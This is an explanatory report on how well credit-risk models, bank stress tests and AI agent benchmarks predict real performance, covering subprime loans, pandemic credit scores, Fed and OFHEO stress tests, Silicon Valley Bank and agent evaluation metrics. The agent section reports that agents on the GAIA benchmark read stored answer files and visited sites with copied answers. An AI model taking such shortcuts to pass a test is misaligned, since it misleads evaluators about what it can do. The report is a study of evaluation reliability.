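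The two papers also differ on whether a longer history helps. Rajan and colleagues expect it to make matters worse by mixing data from different regimes. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. They could both be right, because a mix of years prepares a model for booms and busts like those in the data, but data from earlier years could not show how lenders would behave when they sold nearly all their loans.

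The people who priced these loans seem to have missed the change or ignored it. A pool of riskier loans needs a thicker cushion of junior tranches for its senior tranche to earn an AAA rating. Among pools of 2005 and 2006 loans, Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relation between the thickness of the cushion and their default model's error. The rating agency S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007, after lenders had already made the loans.

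### Credit scores after the pandemic

The next boom in lending began with unusually good credit records. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, a Federal Reserve note by Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), reports that the share of borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23 to 18 percent over the pandemic. People had paid down their credit cards, but some of the improvement came from how lenders reported relief. *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains that paused student loans appeared in credit files as current and in repayment, not in forbearance.

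Late payments on credit cards and car loans began to rise in the third quarter of 2021 and had reached or passed their pre-pandemic levels by early 2023, according to *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025). To measure how much inflated credit scores contributed to this rise, we need to compare pre-pandemic and post-pandemic borrowers with the same score.

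The credit bureau TransUnion studied people whose scores had recently risen. Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study* reports that when these borrowers took out personal loans in the third quarter of 2021, they fell behind about as often as pre-pandemic borrowers with scores 25 points lower. The gap was also 25 points for credit cards, but 10 for car loans. TransUnion maintained that scores still ranked borrowers extremely well.

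These distortions are modest. In Rajan and colleagues' mortgage model, a credit score 10 points lower raises the odds of default by about 9 percent, and one 25 points lower raises them by about 25 percent. If car loans are similarly sensitive and a quarter of a lender's new car borrowers had recently moved up, the odds of default across all its car loans would be only about 2 percent higher than the scores implied. The same calculation for cards gives about 6 percent. These estimates are rough because they apply a relation from old subprime mortgages to other kinds of loan.

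Inflated scores had a much larger effect on the statistics for subprime borrowers. The share of subprime car debt at least 30 days late rose from 12 percent at the end of 2019 to 15.2 percent in the third quarter of 2023. Driscoll and colleagues recalculated the 2023 figure using each borrower's score from late 2019 and got 10.4 percent. Many of the better subprime borrowers had moved into higher categories, leaving a smaller, riskier group.

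The share of all car debt that is late is 3.5 percent whichever scores one uses, because re-sorting the same borrowers can't change the total. So the calculation shows that the subprime figures exaggerated the deterioration, but not how many extra defaults the inflated scores caused. To work that out, we would also need to know how many loans lenders would have refused if scores hadn't risen. There were probably some, since the CFPB believes higher scores helped widen access to credit.

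### Other causes of the rise

The timing suggests that inflated credit scores weren't the main cause of the rise in late car payments. In *The Role of Credit Scores*, Sánchez and Mori (2023) find that the largest wave of people reaching a score of 600 or more came between the second quarter of 2020 and the end of 2021. But in *Rising Auto Loan Delinquencies and High Monthly Payments*, Adams, Bord and Sannoh (2024) find that the rise in late payments came mainly from loans made since 2022. If inflated scores were the main problem, loans made in 2021 should have done about as badly as those later loans. The comparison isn't perfect, because American Banker's *Auto loan delinquencies tick up as inflation hits nonprime borrowers* suggests that leftover stimulus money and savings were still helping some borrowers pay after the relief had ended.

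Cars had also become much more expensive. Monthly payments on new car loans rose by nearly 30 percent between 2020 and 2023. The share of car loans that fell behind within two years increased between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, and Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?*, cite an estimate that higher payments explain roughly 40 percent of that increase. Car prices contributed more to the rise in payments than interest rates did. General inflation also left people with less money each month for the car, especially those with low credit scores.

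Looser lending standards probably mattered as well. Central Banking's *US auto loan delinquencies focused in new lending* lists them as a key factor in car loan delinquencies, alongside higher payments. For credit cards, Adams and colleagues' 2025 note cites research that found that laxer standards and growing card debt strongly predict late payments. This cause is hard to separate from inflated scores, because a lender that keeps its cutoff at 620 while scores rise has in effect loosened its standards.

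The mix of borrowers changed twice. *Delinquency Rates and the “Missing Originations” in the Auto Loan Market* (Bord and Nathe, 2022) shows that lenders made fewer new loans to risky borrowers early in the pandemic, which helped keep late payments low. Some of the later rise in late payments may therefore have been a return to normal as those borrowers came back. Then interest rates jumped in 2022. Credit modeler Joseph Breeden argues that a sudden rise in rates changes who applies for a loan in ways that scores don't capture. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) finds that mortgages made from 2022 to 2024 were riskier than earlier ones, even among borrowers in the same score band.

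That is good evidence that a score meant something different after the pandemic. However, it doesn't show that relief had inflated the scores, since a change in who applied would have the same effect. None of these studies estimates how much of the overall rise in late payments came from distorted scores. For car loans, the available evidence suggests that distorted scores contributed little compared with higher payments.

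### The record up to 2026

Some of the distortion lasted for years. Federal relief for student loans ended in October 2024, and missed payments began to appear in credit files again. In Cox Automotive's *End of Student Loan Relief Reshapes Auto Lending*, an executive at the scoring company FICO estimates that about two million people with car loans had a late student loan added to their files in the first quarter of 2025. One in five of them lost 100 points or more from their credit scores. A lender that approved one of these people a few months earlier relied on a score that left out a serious debt problem, though the person may have kept paying for the car.

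Cheney and colleagues report that the share of car loans at least 60 days late reached 1.68 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since 2008. Loans made between 2021 and 2023 accounted for over 62 percent of car loans in default. But the rate at which subprime borrowers fell behind for the first time had been fairly stable since late 2022. The total kept growing mostly because late loans stayed late longer before the lender repossessed the car or wrote off the debt.

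Lenders may have caused part of the record delinquency rate by letting more borrowers move missed payments to the end of the loan. About 3.5 percent of securitized subprime car loans received such an extension in 2025, about one percentage point more than three years earlier. Many of these borrowers may then have fallen behind again, which would make new trouble look more common than it was. The record rate is therefore weak evidence that lenders were still misjudging new borrowers in 2025. Forbearance had distorted the 2020 figures in the opposite direction by making late payments look too rare.

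### Correcting the pandemic data

Breeden proposes that lenders keep the data from 2020 and 2021 when they train new models, but remove the effect of the period. The method splits the log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), into three parts:

log-odds = *F*(*a*) + *G*(*v*) + *H*(*t*).

*F* depends on the loan's age *a*, since borrowers rarely default in the first month. *G* depends on the date *v* when the lender made the loan, and reflects the quality of that period's borrowers. *H* depends on the calendar date *t*, and includes everything that affected all borrowers at once, such as a recession or a stimulus payment. The method doesn't require an explanation for changes in *H*, so it avoids the reliance on unemployment that ruined forecasts in 2020.

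Breeden then fits a credit score with *F* and *H* held fixed, so the score has to explain only the differences between borrowers. This is meant to keep the model from rating people as safe just because they borrowed when few borrowers defaulted.

A loan's age is always the current date minus the date the lender made it, so the data can't determine how to divide a steady trend among the three parts. Breeden assumes that *H* has no long-run trend, which is reasonable for data that cover several recessions.

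Breeden trained models on mortgages bought by Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, and used the Gini coefficient (twice the AUC, minus one) to measure how well they ranked borrowers. On data from 2020–21, the correction raised the Gini by about 0.28. The Gini of a model trained on 2016–17 data, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.73. In the journal version of the paper, Breeden explains that the correction helps models during training by separating borrowers' own risk from the effects of the period.

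That can't be the whole explanation, because data from 2016–17 contain no pandemic distortion to remove. The test scored each loan once a month, and the corrected models also received the actual value of *H* for each month. They could therefore give every loan a higher risk in the worst months of 2020 than in calmer ones, regardless of the borrower. Much of the gain probably comes from this adjustment, which wouldn't help a lender choose between two applicants on the same day. Nobody knew *H* in advance, either.

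A model trained on pandemic data is better tested on later data. On data from 2022–23, a model trained on 2020–21 data had a Gini of 0.51 without the correction and 0.50 with it. Models trained on 2016–17 data scored 0.54 without it and 0.52 with it. Training on pandemic data therefore did little harm to the ranking of these borrowers, and the correction did not improve it. The correction might still make the predicted level of defaults more accurate, which the Gini does not measure. Breeden also reports larger benefits for car loans, credit cards and personal loans, based on banks' private data.

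### Selection or a changed world?

Optimization helped to create the subprime losses. A lender that kept interviewing applicants would have paid for information that loan buyers ignored, and would have had fewer loans to sell. Lenders that considered only the recorded variables were therefore more profitable. In the journal version of their paper, Rajan and colleagues describe an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported ones suggested a worse borrower. The default model optimized nothing itself, but its predictions went wrong because lenders were optimizing the variables it used as inputs. Falling house prices then made the losses much larger.

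After the pandemic, credit models missed losses mostly because outside conditions had changed what scores meant. Governments paused payments to help people through the crisis, which also raised credit scores. Lenders' cutoffs played a smaller part by selecting borrowers whose scores had risen. If a lender accepts everyone who scores above 620, and relief temporarily raises some people's scores by 15 points while leaving the rest unchanged, all the extra borrowers it accepts will be people whose scores were raised by relief. This form of the optimizer's curse occurs without any change in the lender's behaviour.

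Adams and colleagues' 2025 note shows that the rise in scores has gradually begun to reverse since the relief ended, and updated scores will reflect the reversal. Subprime lenders, however, had no reason to go back to interviewing applicants while investors kept buying their loans. Even when a model was refitted every year and given future house prices, its error was larger for loans made in 2006 than for those made in 2005.

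## How well do bank stress tests find hidden exposures?

Models fitted to loans from the 1990s were of little use in predicting how loans from 2006 would perform, partly because the data contained no nationwide collapse in house prices. Stress tests fill such gaps with a hypothetical severe recession. Regulators estimate what each bank would lose in it and require the bank to hold enough capital to get through. Capital, the money that belongs to a bank's shareholders, absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do.

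The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs the best-known stress test, which covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The largest banks take it every year, and most of the smaller ones take it every second year.

### The 2026 test, step by step

The Fed's 2026 stress test started with a hypothetical scenario in which unemployment rose by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fell 30 percent, commercial property prices fell 39 percent and share prices fell 58 percent. Interest rates fell to 0.1 percent on three-month government debt and 2.3 percent on ten-year debt. For ten banks with large trading or custody businesses, the test also included a sudden market shock, the failure of a major trading partner, or both.

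Next, the Fed feeds the scenario and each bank's data into the Fed's own models to project losses over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks in the test would together lose 1.5 percent of their ordinary domestic mortgages, 8.8 percent of their commercial property loans and 17.1 percent of their credit card balances. A bank's overall loan loss rate therefore depends heavily on the types of loans it makes. The projected rate was 0.7 percent for Charles Schwab and 20.7 percent for Synchrony, a card lender.

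Other models project each bank's income, which has to cover these losses before capital does.

| All 32 banks, nine quarters | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Income after running costs | 719.0 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −634.7 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Credit losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Profit before tax | 1.2 |

The Fed then converts these results into a path for each bank's capital ratio. The main ratio divides common equity, the most reliable type of capital, by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. For the 32 banks together, it started at 12.8 percent, fell to 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter of the scenario and ended at 12.7 percent. The regulatory minimum is 4.5 percent. The lowest ratio for any bank was 6.7 percent, at First Citizens.

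The last step is to set each bank's capital requirement. A bank must hold a stress capital buffer on top of the 4.5 percent minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, or 2.5 percent if that is larger. The biggest banks also have a surcharge. First Citizens' ratio fell by 4.5 points, which would normally mean a requirement of at least 9 percent. At 20 of the 32 banks, the ratio fell by less than 2.5 points or rose, so many of them would have had the minimum 2.5 percent buffer. The new buffers did not take effect in 2026, because the Fed had frozen the existing ones until 2027 while it reconsidered its models.

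The income projections deserve as much suspicion as the loss projections. Banks' projected net interest income, what they earn on loans and securities minus what they pay for funding, was $1,270 billion in 2026. If that was 10 percent too high, the capital ratio at the end of the scenario would be about one percentage point lower before tax. The ratio's total projected fall, from the start to its lowest point, was 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 points in 2025, when fewer banks took part. Projected loan losses rose in 2026, but higher net interest income more than offset the increase, partly because the Fed's models project more income under stress for banks that have recently earned more. A risky strategy that earns more in calm years can therefore improve a bank's result, unless the loss models capture the risk.

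### Why a scenario needs no probability

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced the scenario in February without giving a probability for it. A stress test estimates what a bank would lose if unemployment rose to 10 percent and house prices fell by 30 percent, and that estimate can be right whether such a recession happens once in twenty years or once in two hundred. Stress tests therefore avoid Lo's problem of needing centuries of data, because they don't use the probabilities that VaR and expected shortfall require.

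When regulators choose a scenario, they still have to decide how severe a recession banks should prepare for. A bank could survive almost anything if it held enough capital, but it would lend less or charge more. The decision therefore inevitably depends partly on a rough sense of how likely such a recession is.

Stress tests also depend on historical data through their loss models. Modelers use data from past recessions to estimate how many card borrowers will default when unemployment reaches 10 percent. If the relation between unemployment and defaults has changed since then, the projected loss can be far too small even when the scenario is severe enough.

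### Working backwards from failure

An ordinary stress test misses any danger that its designers leave out of the scenario. In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from an unacceptable outcome, such as the loss of all its capital, and looks for conditions that would cause it. After the 2008 crisis, British regulators required banks to run these tests.

Imagine a bank with $10 billion in cash, $40 billion in loans and $50 billion in long-term government bonds. It has $92 billion in deposits and $8 billion in capital. The bonds lose about 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If the bank holds them until they mature, it gets its money back and never has to record the loss. If it has to sell them all after rates rise by about 2.7 percentage points, the loss wipes out the $8 billion.

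Bad loans could make the bank fail, but a fifth of its loans would have to become worthless. It could also fail if interest rates rose while depositors were leaving. Higher rates lower the price of the bank's bonds, and once its cash ran out, it would have to sell them at that lower price.

If rates rise by 2.7 points, the bonds are worth about $42 billion, and the bank loses its capital if it has to sell all of them. Withdrawals of about $52 billion, or 57 percent of deposits, would force it to do so. If rates rise by 4 points, each bond loses 24 percent, so selling bonds that cost $33 billion is enough to wipe out the bank's capital, and it fails after withdrawals of about $35 billion, or 38 percent of deposits. The search produces a list of such combinations, and nobody needs to judge how plausible they are until then. Losing 38 percent of deposits in a short time is hard to imagine for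 a bank whose depositors are millions of insured households, but much easier to imagine for one whose depositors are a few thousand companies in the same business with balances far above the insurance limit.

The 2026 scenario would have made this bank look safer, because the scenario's 1.8-point fall in ten-year rates would have raised the value of the bonds by roughly $5 billion.

Reverse stress tests can also miss exposures, because they can only find failures that the analyst's model of the bank allows for. An analyst who assumes that deposits are fixed, for example, will not find that a run could make the bank fail.

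### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against defaults. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade building a stress test to set their capital requirements, and put it into force in 2002. In a paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that if the companies held the capital the test required, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

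Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force, up to June 2008. On 6 September 2008, the government judged them insolvent and took control. The rescue cost $187.5 billion.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate the chance that a borrower would default or repay early. The model used the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth, and a few other variables. OFHEO never re-estimated any of their weights.

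The relationship between down payments and default changed a great deal. In data from before 2000, a borrower with a down payment of less than 10 percent was about four times as likely to default as one with a down payment of over 40 percent. In data from 2001 to 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

Frame and colleagues gave the model the true path of house prices and interest rates to separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario. It predicted that about 0.5 percent of the loans would default within two years. The actual rates were about 2.0 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008, four to five times as high. Re-estimating the model every quarter, with data available to OFHEO at the time, cut the errors after 2006 by about half. Adding local unemployment and county-level house prices reduced them further. Credit scores and documentation made little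 difference, unlike in the subprime market.

Frame and colleagues then ran OFHEO's ten-year stress test with each version of the model. The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45 percent of the loans they guaranteed, so a version gave a useful warning only if it projected losses above that level.

| Default model | When projected loss first passed 0.45% | Projected loss in the quarter of the takeover |
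|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The original model thus raised the alarm in the quarter when the companies failed.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO based it on house prices in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, because the law required it to use a bad regional episode. Prices in the scenario fell 11 percent from peak to trough, while the national index fell almost 18 percent after 2006. Frame and colleagues largely excuse this, since hardly anyone expected such a fall and a test can't cover every disaster. They are more critical of the scenario's first ten quarters, when prices rose by 2 percent, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. With the actual path of prices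 and the best of the three models, the projected loss would have exceeded the minimum by the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

Even this improved test implies that the companies could have survived with no capital at all if the same housing bust had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find hard to believe. The test gave this result because it covered only loans already on the books, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. That was a fair point, but leaving those loans out meant that a fast-deteriorating business could look sound until it had already taken on the bad loans.

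### What publishing the model did

The law required OFHEO to describe its test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it, so OFHEO printed every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. To change any of them, OFHEO had to repeat a formal public process, in which it faced two companies that spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007 and had friends on the committees that set its budget. Frame and colleagues think this is why OFHEO left the model unchanged.

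In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, an earlier version of the paper, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) argued that publication let the companies take risks that the model missed, such as lending to people with weak credit histories, and so "manage to the stress test". By 2015 they claimed only that publication would have allowed this.

The softer version fits their data better. Down payments on the companies' new loans shrank only slightly during the boom, and the credit score of a borrower near the bottom of the range fell from 650 to 625 between 1999 and 2007. Loan quality declined somewhat, but it doesn't look like the two firms were systematically looking for the model's weak spots. Most of the model's failure came from outdated weights, which would have been easy to fix.

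### The pandemic analysis of 2020

In February 2020, the Fed published that year's stress test scenario, in which unemployment peaked at 10 percent. By April, actual unemployment was far higher. When the Fed released the results in June, it added an analysis of three harsher paths for the economy. In the V-shaped path, unemployment peaked at 19.5 percent and the economy recovered quickly. The U-shaped path had a lower peak of 15.6 percent and a slow recovery, and the W-shaped path had a second slump.

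Projected loan losses across 34 banks ranged from $560 billion to $700 billion. The banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.0 percent to 9.5 percent in the V-shaped recovery and to 7.7 percent in the W-shaped one. The Fed said most banks would remain well capitalized, but several would come close to the minimum in the two slower recoveries. It did not say which ones. It stopped large banks from buying back shares, capped their dividends and ran a second full test later in the year.

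The banks did not suffer losses on that scale, and the combined ratio ended 2020 at about 13 percent, higher than it began. Like most banks' own loss models, the analysis had left out government support for households. The Fed's figures were estimates for a hypothetical economy with mass unemployment and no such support, a combination that did not occur. So we can't use the episode to judge whether the loss estimates were accurate, or to conclude that the banks would have survived without the government's support.

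The analysis was still useful. Within a few months of a shock that no scenario had included, it gave the Fed a rough idea of how bad things could get and a reason to keep capital in the banks. The Fed could do this because, unlike OFHEO, it was free to create new scenarios at short notice.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, resembled the imaginary example above. The bank served technology start-ups. During the boom in technology funding, its assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds. These carried almost no risk of default and paid more than short-term debt. Then the Fed raised its policy rate from near zero to above 4.5 percent in under a year, and the bonds lost value. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. On 8 March the bank announced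 that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the time regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The Fed had never put the bank through its stress test. A 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 rules had relaxed the requirements for banks of its size, and under the phase-in period its first test would have come in 2024.

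A stress test probably would not have helped much anyway. Long-term interest rates fell in the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, as they usually do in a recession, so the bank's bonds would have gained value on paper. In 2023 the Fed also tested a market shock with rising inflation and interest rates, but only on the trading books of the very largest banks. The rules also let a bank of this size leave paper losses on its bonds out of its capital ratio. And the test measures a bank's capital in a recession, not its ability to pay depositors who all withdraw on the same day.

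The same gap remained in 2026. Interest rates again fell in the main scenario, and the resulting gains on securities helped add about $43 billion to the capital of the banks that count those gains.

The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published in April 2023, blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also found that supervisors had not grasped how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it grew, and had not forced it to fix the ones they did find. It concluded that lighter rules after 2018 and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made this worse.

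The review also describes how the bank changed assumptions in its own risk models. Its measure of long-term interest rate risk had exceeded the internal limit on and off for years. In April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank. This lowered the measured risk, though the bank had not sold any bonds or bought any protection. Managers had also been removing hedges against rising rates because they worried that falling rates would reduce income. When an internal test of the bank's cash reserves gave bad results later that year, the bank switched to more lenient assumptions for that test too.

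This is much closer to a selected exposure than anything at Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The long-term bonds raised the bank's income as long as rates stayed low, and the hedges that would have limited the risk cost money. A manager judged on income therefore had a reason to buy the bonds and get rid of the hedges.

### Do banks game the rules?

The best evidence comes from capital rules closely related to stress tests. Under international standards introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital each loan required. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German banks that moved their loans to the new system in stages. The same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under fixed requirements, which allows an unusually clean comparison.

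Loans under the banks' own models had lower predicted default rates but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known the risk was higher than their models predicted. The understatement was larger at banks that had more to gain from it.

Nobody has shown anything as damning about the Fed's test, which uses the Fed's models. Banks do respond to it. In *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (2018), Acharya, Berger and Roman found that tested banks cut their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. Regulators want roughly that result, although some of those borrowers presumably went to lenders that weren't tested.

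In a more ambiguous case, S&P Global (2026) reports that the trading positions some banks held in late 2024 helped the overall results of the 2025 test, and that the Fed attributed those positions to "atypical client behavior". The clients may have had their own reasons, but the case shows how much a result can depend on what a bank happens to hold around the test date.

A bank could game a stress test by moving its exposure to risks the scenario leaves out. Suppose it can earn an extra percentage point either by lending to property developers or by buying long-term bonds. If commercial property crashes in the scenario and interest rates fall, the property loans raise the bank's required capital and the bonds may lower it. A bank that wants the most profit for its capital will choose the bonds, which replaces its exposure to a property crash with exposure to a rise in interest rates, which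 the scenario doesn't test. The same thing happens under a VaR cap. Managers can cause this shift just by comparing returns on capital, without trying to deceive anyone.

Banks have more trouble tailoring their exposures to a stress test when the scenario changes every year in ways they can't foresee. This is the main reason for keeping parts of the test secret.

### The fight over disclosure

Banks have complained for years that the Fed's secret models produced capital requirements that swung from year to year. In December 2024, industry groups sued. Hintze (2026), writing for an association of risk managers, says the suit prompted the proposals the Fed made in October 2025. The Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenario. It also proposed to seek comments on future scenarios and important changes to the models.

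One argument for openness is fairness. A bank's capital requirement affects how much it can lend and pay out, and the bank can't effectively challenge that requirement without seeing how it was calculated. In a supporting statement, the Federal Reserve (2025) adds that public feedback would help the Board improve its models. This is plausible, since outside economists could have spotted OFHEO's stale weights years earlier, and Frame and colleagues could diagnose the failure so precisely only because OFHEO had published everything.

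Critics could see OFHEO's model for six years, yet it didn't change. Publication made errors easier to find but harder to correct. There was a hint of the same problem in 2026, when the Fed left its models largely unchanged because they were out for public comment. One year's delay does little harm, and the Fed has far more independence than OFHEO had. Still, every significant future change will now have to go through a process in which the banks have the most money at stake. The first round drew five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

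The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important model changes. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the larger loss will count. From 2028, a bank tested in two consecutive years will have a buffer based on the average of its two results.

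Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would substantially weaken the tests and the banks' ability to withstand a crisis. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the test has become too hollow to set capital requirements, and that supervisors should use it more freely to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banking groups welcomed the changes and said that openness would make the test more accurate.

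The second market shock improves the stress test because a bank that hedges against one known shock may be badly exposed to the other, and hedging against both costs more.

Averaging results over two years is more doubtful. The Fed expects it and the other changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, without much effect on their overall level. Averaging alone would halve the typical swing if each year's result varied independently, because the change in a two-year average is half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before. But averaging also initially halves the response to a real change. If a bank takes on new risks and its result goes from 3 percent to 5, its buffer will rise only to 4 in the first year. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went from apparently sound to insolvent in less time than the full increase would take to apply.

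### What the tests catch, and whether banks are safer

Stress tests are good at finding large exposures to a danger that somebody has thought of and that past data describe reasonably well. For example, the Fed can see from loan records that a bank has lent heavily to property developers, and it has data from several property slumps. The 2026 results differ widely between banks, mostly for understandable reasons. A test can also add up risks across banks. If thirty banks have lent to the same kind of borrower, each may see no problem in its own steady record, but the Fed can apply the same shock to all of them at once.

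Stress tests miss dangers that their scenarios leave out, as they did for years with a rise in interest rates. They can also misjudge losses from a danger that is in the scenario if the relation between the two has changed, as it had for OFHEO's borrowers with small down payments. The Fed assumes that a bank's assets stay broadly the same during the nine quarters, which avoids speculation about future loans but gives no warning about a bank that is growing or changing quickly. Runs on deposits need a different kind of test.

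It is harder to tell whether the tests have made banks safer. The case is strongest for the first test, in 2009. Regulators examined the 19 largest American banks in the middle of the crisis, found that ten needed more capital and gave them six months to raise it. Many observers credited the published results with reducing uncertainty about the banks. Frame and colleagues point out that this worked because the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that investors wouldn't. They think the banks that fell short would almost certainly have faced runs without that promise.

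Large banks have held much more capital since the crisis than they did before it. The annual tests probably contributed, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of international rules, which raised capital requirements over the same years. Acharya and colleagues provide more direct evidence, finding that tested banks took less credit risk. Passing can also allow banks to pay out capital. After every bank passed in 2026, the largest ones returned more money to shareholders than in any earlier round, breaking the 2019 record, according to 鲍.

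The banks' resilience in 2020 is weaker evidence for the stress tests than it seems, because households received so much government help. Since the annual tests began, these banks have not been through a long recession without such help, so nobody has been able to compare the Fed's projected losses with real ones.

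## What do agent evaluations measure, and what do they miss?

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a database, to complete a task. Developers usually evaluate an agent by giving it a fixed set of tasks under normal conditions and counting how many it completes. Most tests of AI agents don't include a severe hypothetical scenario like the recession in a bank stress test, which is used to estimate the bank's losses.

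### From tasks to a headline number

A benchmark consists of tasks, an environment for the agent and a grader. In τ-bench, a widely used customer service benchmark, the agent can look up and change records in a simulated company database. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a refund or a different flight. When the conversation ends, the grader passes the run only if the database matches the one a reference solution would have produced and the agent told the customer certain required facts. The headline score is the share of runs that pass, averaged over all the tasks.

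A grading mistake can change this number a great deal. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database by running the reference solution in the same database the agent used, and it does not undo the changes afterwards. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports grading 4,320 runs with separate software that read the database after those changes, so it compared the reference solution with itself. This gave a pass rate of 94.3 percent, when the correct figure was 65.5 percent. Correcting the error lowered each agent's pass rate by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. τ-bench's own software avoids the error by recording the agent's result before it runs the reference solution.

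Agents can also score well without doing the task. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that its agents could read the GAIA answers in a stored file, and that many went straight to websites with copies of them. The researchers have since closed these routes. Until then, an agent's score could depend on having access to the answers, which a customer's task would not provide.

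### Equal averages, unequal consistency

Most developers report pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt. Two other measures use *k* attempts at each task. One is pass^*k*, the share of tasks that the agent completes in every attempt, and the other is pass@*k*, the share that it completes in at least one.

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent X has an 80 percent chance of completing any task, independently each time. Agent Y always completes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20.

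| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |

Y is easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. X is better if someone can easily check the results and run it again after a failure. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, reports pass^5 but not pass@*k*, on the grounds that engineers want an agent to work when they ask it to.

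An agent with a high pass^*k* can still fail more often when conditions change. If the kind of request that Y can't handle grows from 20 percent of the total to 60 percent, Y's success rate falls to 40 percent, while X's stays at 80. Running a thousand copies of Y doesn't help, because they all fail on the same requests.

Pass@*k* has a different weakness. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper about agents that operate ordinary software, shows that on an unchanging benchmark, pass@*k* equals the expected success rate of a program that blindly replays one stored successful run, even though such a program would fail if a button moved.

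*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One agent's average chance of solving a task was 34.4 percent in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). If all the tasks had been equally hard for it and its attempts independent, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5 percent. So it solved some tasks reliably, some occasionally, and many not at all.

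The unbiased estimate of pass^*k* is the share of all possible sets of *k* recorded attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. Raising the success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this method gives answers that are too high on average.

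### What more repetition can and can't fix

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models, each in several set-ups, 60,000 times in total. Across ten identical repeats of the whole benchmark, the scores for a single set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to choose their most likely next word each time didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remained. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first tool calls differed as a result, and only one run solved the problem.

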